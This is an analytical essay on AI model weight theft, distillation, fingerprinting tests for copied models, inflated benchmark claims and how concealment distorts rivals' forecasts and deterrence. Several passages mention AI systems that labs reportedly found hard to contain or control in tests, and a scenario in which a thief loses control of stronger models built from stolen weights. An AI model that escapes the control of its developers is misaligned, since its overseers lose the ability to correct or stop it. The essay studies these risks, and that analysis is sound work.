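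People also disputed how many chips DeepSeek had. SemiAnalysis, an American firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation and had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. Both this estimate and the figure of 2,048 could be right, since a company can own far more chips than it uses for one run. But DeepSeek looked like a small team that had made American restrictions on chip exports irrelevant if it had 2,048 chips, and like a well-funded developer that had used its money carefully if it had 50,000.

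DeepSeek published the qualification along with the number, so it was not bluffing as Khrushchev had. But it had little reason to correct foreigners who ignored the qualification, and an exact count of its chips might have raised questions about how it had obtained them. American officials have since accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

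### How much the copying explains

Much of what made V3 cheap could not have come from an American model's answers. DeepSeek divided the model into many specialised parts and used only a few of them for each token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are in use at a time. It also compressed the information the model keeps in memory while it writes, and did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. DeepSeek had described the compression method in May 2024, months before V3. Other developers could read the papers and study the published weights, so this evidence is far easier to check than the accusations.

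DeepSeek's own work also contributed a lot to R1's reasoning. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a computer could mark, without showing it any examples of reasoning. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its comparable model from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, soon used the same kind of training to teach a small model to check its own work on number puzzles. Their result supports DeepSeek's account of the method, but not its account of the data behind V3.

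Distillation better explains gains in coding, use of tools and manner of answering, which it can improve quickly and which Anthropic says the Chinese developers targeted. It also saves a developer from paying people to write and grade examples. The size of the effect probably varied, since Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges for MiniMax but only about 150,000 for DeepSeek. A small set of well-chosen examples can still be valuable, though. DeepSeek got its own striking result with 800,000 examples, and it may have collected more from other companies' models.

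American models may also have helped with the engineering. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its own software. Although this isn't distillation, anyone judging what MiniMax's engineers could do alone would have to account for it.

Anthropic argues that people who did not know about distillation mistook rapid Chinese progress for proof that clever engineering could defeat export controls. It says much of that progress depended on American models. The warning is reasonable, though Anthropic supports those controls and competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies go much further and call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The number of requests is evidence that the developers wanted the answers, but it doesn't measure how much worse their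 models would have been without them.

An American who accepted the agencies' view could now make the opposite mistake and underestimate Chinese engineers. Anyone can test how good the published models are, but those tests don't show how good the next ones would be if American companies managed to stop the copying. Chinese developers continued to improve after Anthropic exposed three of them in February. Moonshot released K3 in July, and in September Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). But their accusers say Moonshot and Z.ai were still distilling American models in 2026, so neither release shows what the two companies could do without doing so.

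## What a developer holding stolen weights could hide, release or overstate

The most detailed public account of a state stealing an AI model's weights is a fictional one, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises to tell a month-by-month story of the next few years of AI, in which China steals an American model.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

In the story, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain, mainly because China has only 12% of the world's AI computing power. In 2026 Chinese intelligence thinks it could steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. It can take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that it might never reach. It waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed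 of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

OpenBrain discovers the theft the same morning, when an AI system monitoring its network detects an unusual data transfer. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. DeepCent uses Agent-2 to speed up its own research. By August it is only two months behind OpenBrain, but it works at half the pace because it is still short of chips. In a later scenario, AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the theft of Agent-2 again succeeds but is "not subtle".

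*AI 2027* put OpenBrain's security in 2026 at level 3 of RAND's scale, about where the reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic. It is much less certain that a real victim would notice a theft within hours. In the story, DeepCent can't hide Agent-2 from Washington and has already suffered the retaliation, but an undetected thief would have more choices.

### A developer a year behind

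Suppose a developer has copied a rival's best weights without the rival knowing, and both companies' models improve by one month of progress every month. On the day of the theft, the developer's own best model is at month 0, the best model the rival sells is at month 8, and the stolen model, the rival's best internal one, is at month 12. With these invented numbers, the rival would be selling a model as capable as the stolen one after four months, so the stolen model would quickly lose its commercial value.

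| Months after the theft | Developer's own best model | Best model the rival sells | Stolen model | Capability jump if the developer shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 0 |

The stolen model outperforms the rival's commercial models for only four months. During that time, it is at least eight months ahead of what observers expect from the developer. If the developer waits until the model would no longer look surprising, customers will already be able to buy something better.

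Real progress is less regular, but a stolen lead would still shrink over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that better chips and methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of performance. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train even better models, so the victim would probably keep advancing while others caught up with the stolen model.

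### Keeping the model inside

A developer that hid the model could still use it for research. *AI 2027* estimates that Agent-1's weights would have let China speed up its research by nearly 50%. It attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If the 50% applies only to algorithms, overall progress would be about 25% faster, and the developer's own best model would advance by 15 months' worth of progress in a year instead of 12. A model like Agent-2, which triples the pace of work on algorithms, would double overall progress and raise that to 24 months. These speeds are OpenBrain's, and a thief with fewer chips would gain less, as DeepCent does.

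The developer would own the models that came out of this research and could sell them. Observers would see the company start to improve faster, but that happens for many reasons. Using the stolen model for research therefore brings some commercial benefit without showing the model to anyone, though the benefit comes later and is smaller than the value of the model itself.

The developer's government might prefer to use the model for intelligence work, such as reading intercepted messages or looking for flaws in software. A government with few spare chips would have to choose between this work and research.

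A developer that kept its model secret would give up the revenue and influence that a leading model brings, and would find it hard to make full use of the model. Engineers who didn't know about the theft would wonder where such a good model had come from, and any who did know could reveal the theft. Beria had the same problem with his physicists, and solved it by letting only two people see everything.

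The new owner might also be unable to control the stolen capability, a danger that no earlier holder in these cases faced. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which an American developer pauses work on a powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign state then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. They warn that the state could lose control of the stronger models.

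That part of the scenario has become more realistic. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that recent advances had made internal models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. A thief would have the same problem but not the engineers who had been studying it, and could hardly ask outsiders for help.

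### Releasing something weaker

The developer could instead publish a model only a little better than observers expected, at 2 or 3 on the scale above. This degraded release would bring in some money and give the victim no obvious reason to investigate.

Selling a weaker model than the stolen one would look ordinary because honest developers also hold back their strongest models. According to Mills, both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future leading models internal. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, while Anthropic said that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, though keeping a model internal didn't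 make it safe.

A thief could give the same reasons for holding something back, and observers would have trouble objecting, because safety is a respectable reason for not releasing a model and outsiders can't test an unreleased one. *AI 2027* anticipated some of this, though its example is a developer that had not stolen its models. OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research and sells a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3. America's allies are furious when they learn that they had seen only "obsolete models".

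How far the developer would go depends on what it would lose if someone traced the theft. Suppose each month of ability above the expected level is worth 1 to the developer, and the chance of someone tracing the theft rises with the square of the jump, reaching 50% for the full 12 months. For a jump of *x* months and a loss of *L*, the release is worth

*x* − *L* × *x*²/288

This is greatest when *x* is 144/*L*, up to the maximum of 12.

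| Loss if someone traces the theft | Most profitable jump | Chance of tracing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 months (the whole model) | 50% | 9 |
| 24 | 6 months | 12.5% | 3 |
| 72 | 2 months | 1.4% | 1 |

A developer with a lot to lose would release a model only slightly better than its own work, and so would gain little from the theft. But the formula probably overstates the appeal of caution, because it treats every month of ability as equally valuable. Customers who can already buy a model at 8 may pay very little for one at 2, or even at 6, unless it is much cheaper. The value of a release might therefore rise sharply once the model passed the best one on sale, which would tempt a company to take a larger risk than the table suggests.

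### Showing the whole model

If the developer released the stolen model at full strength, it would have the best model on the market for about four months. That could be long enough to raise a great deal of money or recruit the engineers it needs to build a successor.

The period could last longer if the victim had decided not to sell its best models. The public would then have no original to compare with the copy, so only the victim could recognise it. To convince anyone else, the victim might have to show outsiders a model it considered too dangerous to release, and it would have to tell its customers and investors that it had lost its most valuable file. Some victims might therefore prefer to say nothing.

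But a jump of 12 months would make people ask how the developer had done it. DeepSeek could answer such questions in 2025 by publishing methods that other researchers then tried. A thief would have to describe a training run that never took place, and rivals could check whether the chips, data and methods it described could produce such a model. Refusing to give details would be less suspicious, because leading American companies also keep their methods secret. However, the developer's reputation would then depend on one model that it couldn't improve using the methods that produced it.

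### How well a victim could recognise its model

Researchers have developed tests, known as *fingerprinting*, for whether one model was derived from another. These tests work best when the tester has both sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers that leave traces in the finished model, so two models trained separately should match no better than chance.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 open models of the same design. Their test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which developers had trained the copy on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's open model Llama 2. The test is meant to find copied weights, so it treats a model that learned only from another's answers as independent.

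If the thief published the stolen weights, the victim could probably prove the theft this way. If the thief only sold access, the victim would have to judge from the model's answers, which are poorer evidence. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reading Between the Lines* that a model's calculations pass through many steps that discard information, so its answers reveal much less about its weights.

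Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, tested how well a model's answers alone can show that it is related to another model. They asked models four programming questions, asked again with some letters swapped, and compared how the answers changed. A copy should react to a particular misspelling much as the original does. They used 13 original models and 149 others, some related to the originals and some not. When set to give false alarms for only 1% of unrelated pairs, the test caught about 40% of the related ones. This was the best result among the methods they compared that used only answers and needed no training.

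A victim could act on a match like that, but a negative result shouldn't reassure it much. Suppose the victim initially sees a 5% chance that a surprisingly good new model is a copy of its own. A match would raise that chance to about 68%, but a negative result would lower it only to about 3% because the test misses most copies.

Tests that look inside two models can still be wrong about whether they are related. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports several such tests on 56 models from seven families. Two tests that compared weights never matched unrelated models, but missed 6% and 8% of related pairs. Three others, which compared the models' internal activity as they processed the same text, found every related pair but also wrongly matched between 71% and 100% of unrelated ones. Models trained on similar text apparently represent it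 in similar ways, even when nobody has copied anything. Tang and colleagues' own test made no mistakes on these models, but other researchers still need to try it on models its designers didn't choose.

REEF, the test that matched every unrelated pair, caught about 63% of related pairs with a 1% false-alarm rate in Han and colleagues' comparison. The results differ largely because Tang and colleagues used a fixed cut-off score of 0.5, while Han and colleagues let the cut-off vary. A victim would therefore need to know how similar unrelated models usually look before accusing anyone.

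Unlike other investigators, the victim knows what data it trained the model on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that look for signs of an owner's training data in another model's output. They are expensive because they need either a lot of text from the suspect model or several newly trained models for comparison. Outsiders would also struggle to check the result, since developers are often reluctant to disclose their training data.

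### Copied models that people caught

In the best-known case, an unusual skill revealed the model's origin. In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, and said that training it had cost less than $500. Users noticed that its code closely resembled that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Chinese company ModelBest. The Chinese developers then found that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo strips in Tsinghua's collection, although they had labelled the images of the strips themselves and had not published them. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as their model. The two students apologised and withdrew it.

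This was much stronger evidence than a general similarity would have been, because an independent team had no way to learn the skill. Likewise, the copied hacking tool Jian contained code for Windows 2000 that made sense only in the original. The victim of a weight theft could look for similar oddities without having access to the thief's weights.

A dispute in July 2025 over a model from the Chinese company Huawei ended less clearly. A group calling itself HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and those of Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of such tests, includes a similar one that compares statistics from matching layers of two models. Huawei's AI laboratory denied building Pangu on another company's model, and critics objected that HonestAGI's measure could also give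 high scores for unrelated models. The correlation is weak evidence of copying unless unrelated models are known to score much lower.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) found a possible case with a much simpler test. It asks for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Models favour some answers over others, and these patterns can help to identify them. The test could not distinguish the answers of one company's flagship service, sold under its own brand, from those of an open Qwen model. The company may have done nothing wrong, because the licences of many open models allow others to sell them.

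In all three cases, anyone could examine the suspected original. If someone stole an unreleased model, outsiders could not run these comparisons without the victim's help.

### Claiming more than the model can do

A developer who overstates an AI model's ability risks being found out once other people can use the model. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the American start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open model. Independent testers who downloaded it couldn't reproduce its published scores. Shumer gave some of them access to a private version that did better, but users reported signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised within a week of the announcement. His collaborator, who had trained the model, denied that questions were being passed to Claude and later said a bug in the testing code had inflated some of the scores.

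Meta, a much larger company, had a similar problem in April 2025. It advertised a score that put its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, second on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which it mentioned in its announcement, and had released a different version. LMArena said this was not what it expected from developers. It then tested the version the public could download, which came 32nd.

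Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different tests.

Both claims were discredited within days because users could download the models, whereas Khrushchev's missile claims lasted for years because nobody could inspect most of the Soviet Union. To bluff for longer, a developer has to make claims about something outsiders can't try, such as an internal model. Such claims are now easier to believe because several companies have shown that their internal models are real by publishing mathematical proofs.

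A thief would be especially tempted to overstate its ability to build the next model. Releasing the stolen model would prove that it had one excellent model, and investors and foreign governments would assume, with little encouragement, that it could build another. But the weights would not have given it the victim's methods, staff or chips. The bluff could last until customers expected a successor, perhaps within a year. By then the thief would need to have learned enough from the stolen model to build one, or it would have to steal again from a victim that might now be looking for it.

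### Customers, military use and deterrence

A company that needs customers has to sell something, so it would lose revenue by hiding the stolen model completely. It also has the most to lose if someone traces the theft, partly because business customers may not want to depend on a model that a court could order it to withdraw. If the company is doing reasonably well, its safest course is probably to use the stolen model for research and sell the results. A company about to run out of money has less to protect and might release the whole model.

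A government that wants military or intelligence advantages gives up much less by concealing the model. It doesn't need revenue from the model, and its country's AI companies can keep releasing their own models, so observers see no sign that anything has changed. The main drawbacks are the chips it has to take from other work and the danger of relying on a model that few people have been able to test.

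A government that wants to deter its rivals with a stolen model has to let them know about it. It could publish a difficult proof or demonstrate the model to foreign officials. The victim of the theft would be the easiest rival to convince. Observers usually have to guess how good a secret capability is, but the victim has already tested this one thoroughly. If the thief privately showed that it had the weights, the victim would know almost exactly what the model could do.

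The same knowledge would limit the threat, because the victim would know the model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. It could also estimate from the thief's supply of chips how many copies might be running. Within months the victim would have a newer model, so the thief would have to improve the stolen one, or steal another, to keep the threat impressive.

Revealing the model could also provoke an attack, because the thief has to run it in data centres that the victim's government may be able to find. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres in case America's lead is threatened. A thief without well-protected data centres might therefore prefer to stay quiet, even if it stole the model to frighten someone.

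These aims can conflict within one country. If a government stole the weights and shared them with a company, the company might want to release a better model while the intelligence service wanted to avoid questions. Much of the harm from a careless release would fall on the government, because the victim would start looking for a theft it had not suspected.

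## How concealment and bluff would distort rivals' estimates of an AI developer

When a rival company's model suddenly improves, an observer wants to know how good the company's best model is now, how much of that ability its own engineers could have produced, and how good its models will be in a year. The observer can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. After the Soviet test of 1949, American officials knew that the Soviets could build an atomic bomb, but not how much work their spies had saved them.

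### Errors about strength, skill and pace

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one index. In its September 2026 data, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering came out. The best score among models without this ability had risen about 6 points a year.

This example uses the 14-point rate, but its other details are invented. The leading developer has a model at 160, a rival has one at 150, and both gain 14 points a year. During the year, the rival steals the leader's newest model. At the end of the year, the leader is at 174, and the rival has its own model at 164 and a copy of the leader's at 174. If the rival can improve that copy at its usual pace, it will reach 188 a year later.

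Observers who don't know about the theft will judge the rival by what it shows them:

| What the rival does | Observers' estimate of its best model | Yearly pace they infer | Their forecast for next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the stolen model | 174 (correct) | 24 (10 too high) | 198 (10 too high) |
| Conceals it and releases its own model | 164 (10 too low) | 14 (correct) | 178 (10 too low) |
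| Publishes a degraded release at 168 | 168 (6 too low) | 18 (4 too high) | 186 (2 too low) |
| Steals nothing, but bluffs successfully about having a model at 174 | 174 (10 too high) | 24 (10 too high) | 198 (20 too high) |

If a rival displays a secretly acquired capability, observers judge its current strength correctly but overrate its engineers. Observers will expect the rival to be 10 points ahead of the leader in a year, when it will only be level. If the rival conceals the capability, observers judge its engineers correctly but don't know they have this capability to work with.

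The error in observers' forecast of a rival is the sum of their errors about its strength and its pace. With a degraded release, these two errors nearly cancel out, so the forecast turns out almost right. That will probably make observers more confident in their estimates of strength and pace, even though both are wrong. With a bluff, the two errors add up, and the error in the forecast is larger than either one.

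These figures depend on what the rival can do with the stolen model. If its engineers can't improve it, the rival's best model next year will be its own, at 178. The forecast based on a display is then 20 points too high, and the one based on concealment is correct. If the stolen model instead speeds up the rival's progress by a quarter, the rival will reach 191.5, and observers who don't know about the theft will underestimate it by 13.5 points.

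Observers who find out about the theft can make the opposite mistake. If they conclude that the rival's engineers add only 5 points a year, they will forecast 179, which is 9 too low.

### What a jump says about theft

Observers who treated every capability jump as a sign of theft would mostly accuse honest developers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of developers hold stolen weights and that an honest developer's release shows a jump 10% of the time. Half of the thieves display what they stole. The other half behave exactly like honest developers, so 10% of them show a jump of their own. Out of 2,000 developers:

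| | Show a jump | Make an ordinary release |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 honest developers | 190 | 1,710 |
| 100 thieves | 55 | 45 |
| Chance that such a developer is a thief | 55 in 245, or about 22% | 45 in 1,755, or about 2.6% |

Seeing a jump more than quadruples the probability that a developer is a thief, but almost four in five developers who show one are honest. Seeing an ordinary release roughly halves that probability, even though nearly half of thieves make one.

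If thieves always hid the stolen capability, they would look like other developers, and the probability of theft would stay at 5% whatever a developer released. If one thief in ten showed it, a jump would raise that probability only to about 9%. So if observers start to investigate jumps and thieves respond by hiding more often, jumps become weaker evidence of theft.

A jump is still a good reason for a victim to test whether the new model is a copy of its own. A test that caught 40% of copies and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models, like the best answer-only test described earlier, would flag about 20 of the 50 displayed copies and two of the 190 honest jumps, so a match would raise the probability of theft from 22% to about 91%.

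Observers may also read a jump in capability as a sign of hostile intent, though a company that wants customers has an ordinary reason to release the best model it can.

The assumption that honest developers show a jump 10% of the time may be too low. They release models in steps, so their scores often rise much faster than the long-run trend for a short time. These examples come from Epoch AI's scores:

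| Developer | Models | Days between releases | Points gained | Points expected at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) to o1-preview | 37 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek | V3 to R1 | 25 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3 | 87 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

OpenAI can't have copied o1-preview from a public model, because o1-preview scored higher than any earlier model in the index. DeepSeek's gain followed a new kind of training, which it described publicly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which American officials attributed partly to distillation, had the least surprising gain of the three. The gain was about 3 points more than expected, while Epoch's range of plausible scores for K3 is 5 points wide. The scores alone therefore gave more reason to suspect OpenAI than Moonshot.

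### Evidence besides releases

Observers can also estimate what a developer ought to be able to build. Pilz and colleagues express the usual reasoning as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). A developer invests an amount *i* in computing. The price of hardware, *f*ₕ, determines how many calculations this buys, and the efficiency of the developer's methods, *f*ₐ, determines how good a model those calculations produce. An observer could know all three exactly and still misjudge a developer that had stolen a model, because someone else's investment produced it.

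The formula can also mislead observers about honest developers, because methods are harder to see than chips. According to Pilz and colleagues, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If language models improved at the same rate, an observer whose knowledge of a rival's methods was nine months out of date would think the rival's chips were half as useful as they were.

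Stolen weights would leave most of the available evidence unchanged:

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | Effect of a hidden stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How large a model the developer could train, and how many copies it could run | None |
| Electricity use | How many of the chips are working | Little, since running a stolen model looks much like running any other |
| Hiring | The size and experience of its research team | None, unless it recruits people to work on the stolen model |
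| Publications | Its own methods | None at first, though new results may later come faster |
| Independent tests | The ability of the models it has released | None until it releases something based on the stolen model |

Some of this evidence becomes more useful once an observer knows about the theft, because the quality of the thief's staff and published methods suggests whether it can build a successor to the stolen model.

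An observer trying to find a hidden model has to look for signs of its use. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 to serve customers and 50,000 to train its announced models. The remaining 10,000 could be running a stolen model or ordinary experiments. An informer inside the company or a record of the theft in the victim's network would be much better evidence.

The dispute over how many chips DeepSeek had showed that even evidence about chips is hard to interpret. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that observers rely too much on chips and data centres and should give equal weight to new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data. To show how hard it is to see a rival's progress, Arnold cites a report that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. In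 this case, though, observers missed some public evidence, since DeepSeek had published one of its main efficiency methods in May 2024, eight months before R1.

Independent tests are the best check on a display or a bluff, but they have limited precision. In July 2026 Epoch AI scored Kimi K3 at 157.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model in its index, at 162.5. The gap equals four to five months of progress at 14 points a year. However, the plausible ranges for the two models overlap slightly, so Kimi K3, the best public Chinese model, might have been almost level or considerably further behind. The scores also don't cover anything either company had kept in-house.

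### Whether states could see enough to deter each other

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of deterrence that depends on states watching each other's AI projects. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others by building such a system, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that this threat will deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. For it to work, states have to recognise a dangerous project in time, and the paper describes spying on such projects as relatively easy.

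Some evidence supports this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also say that security at most developers is remarkably lax. The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026 are further evidence, but they concern American companies. Arnold thinks American spies have the harder job, because Chinese companies have close ties to their government and China's counterintelligence services face fewer legal limits. But Chinese developers publish more of their models.

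Arnold mainly worries that states will act on mistakes. American officials might needlessly sabotage a Chinese chip stockpile meant for an ordinary cloud computing service, or they might miss a new model design until it was too late to respond. He also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress. Under the theory, they have a reason to do this, because a state that expects sabotage when it gets too far ahead will want to appear behind.

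Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than advanced AI would be. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, recalls the aircraft filters that caught dust from the first Soviet bomb and doubts that anything similar will reveal the first superintelligent system. Even in 1949, some senior American officials did not believe the evidence. An AI system might also cross the threshold gradually, without an event that anyone could date. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction has "unclear and unmonitorable red lines".

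Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposals would help. They want states to verify where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres. They also say their theory does include a usable red line, the point at which AI systems take over AI research completely. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, so rivals could still step in.

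They are right that a race without any such arrangement could be worse. But their answer doesn't show that states could observe rivals well enough to sabotage the right project at the right time, and a theft would make this harder. Observers might well notice the enormous computing effort needed for automated research, whoever had trained the model doing it, but they would still have to judge how close the effort was to success. If they thought the rival's best model was 10 points weaker than it was, as in the earlier example, they would expect the effort to take almost nine months longer than it would. If the rival had displayed the stolen model instead, they would expect the rival to overtake them within a year, and might attack a project that was only going to keep level with theirs.

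Inspections might not correct these errors. An inspector who confirmed the number and location of a developer's chips would not learn whose model was running on them. To find out, someone would have to compare the developer's weights with the victim's, and both sides would be reluctant to share them.

More spying could also lead to more theft. Arnold warns that little separates monitoring a rival's progress from stealing its secrets to get ahead of it. A spy with enough access to report how good an unreleased model is may also be able to copy it.

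### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Better information could be dangerous if two rivals learn from it that they are almost level. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made this argument in a 2016 model called *Racing to the Precipice*. Each developer has a fixed ability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The developer with the best remaining performance wins, but if it gave up too little for safety, it may cause a disaster that harms everyone. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, the model compares three cases, in which developers know nobody's ability, only their own, or everyone's.

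*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model and gives a formula for the case where two sides know each other's ability and the better performance always wins. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead in ability divided by the *enmity* between the two sides, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how much a side would mind its rival winning without a disaster. If enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk of disaster, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% risk, and one that is only 0.1 ahead accepts an 89% risk.

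When developers know only their own ability, a strong one expects to win even if it is careful, so the danger comes mainly from races between two weak ones. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that secrecy can therefore be safer than openness when enmity is high.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on how much luck is involved. In their version, a side that performs better by an amount *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. In their main example, where abilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, openness is safer when *m* is below about 6 and secrecy is safer above that. At 6, a side that performs better by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When *m* is lower, luck matters more, so cutting corners gains a developer little even in a close race, while openness still leads developers that are far apart to compete less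 hard.

They apply the model to Khrushchev's missile claims, arguing that the United States took risks because it wrongly believed it was behind. The example fits awkwardly because states in the model either know the truth about each other or know that they don't, whereas American analysts held a false belief with some confidence.

A concealed theft would also make the victim overestimate its lead, and the formula suggests this could reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose the victim thinks it leads by 0.9 and so chooses complete safety, but a theft has cut its real lead to 0.1. The thief can now win while giving up almost 0.9 for safety itself, which leaves a risk of disaster of just over 10%. If both sides had known the true gap, the risk would have been 89%. In this example, concealment also lets the thief win the race. A successful bluff about being close would instead raise the risk by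 frightening a careful leader into cutting corners.

This is an extension of the model, not one of its published results. It probably overestimates the thief's abilities, because it assumes that a thief can make the technology safe as easily as its inventor can, even without the inventor's engineers.

A theft could also bring a dangerous technology into use sooner, because stolen weights could let a trailing developer catch up in a day. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that when two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing one is not very capable, the trailing one does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

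Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If either company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each can hold the other to the pace of the safety research by threatening to race if the other does. But if new models stay hidden before release, a company can race unnoticed and build a lead. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and models stay hidden for a year, a company that races gains half a year of full-speed progress before its rival finds out.

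The arrangement can survive longer delays when the danger is greater. In an example using invented values for their formula, a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, both companies discount future profits by 30% a year, and safety research again moves at half speed. If getting ahead of the safety research brings a 6% yearly risk of disaster, the companies can sustain restraint only if models stay hidden for less than about ten months. At 7%, the limit is about two years. Below 5%, they race even if nothing is hidden for long, and from 10% upwards, fear of disaster is enough to restrain them however long the delay.

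Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators would help against a company that secretly trained a better model, because they could watch the training, but they would help less against a thief, which has no training run to watch and could keep the stolen model on computers they never see.
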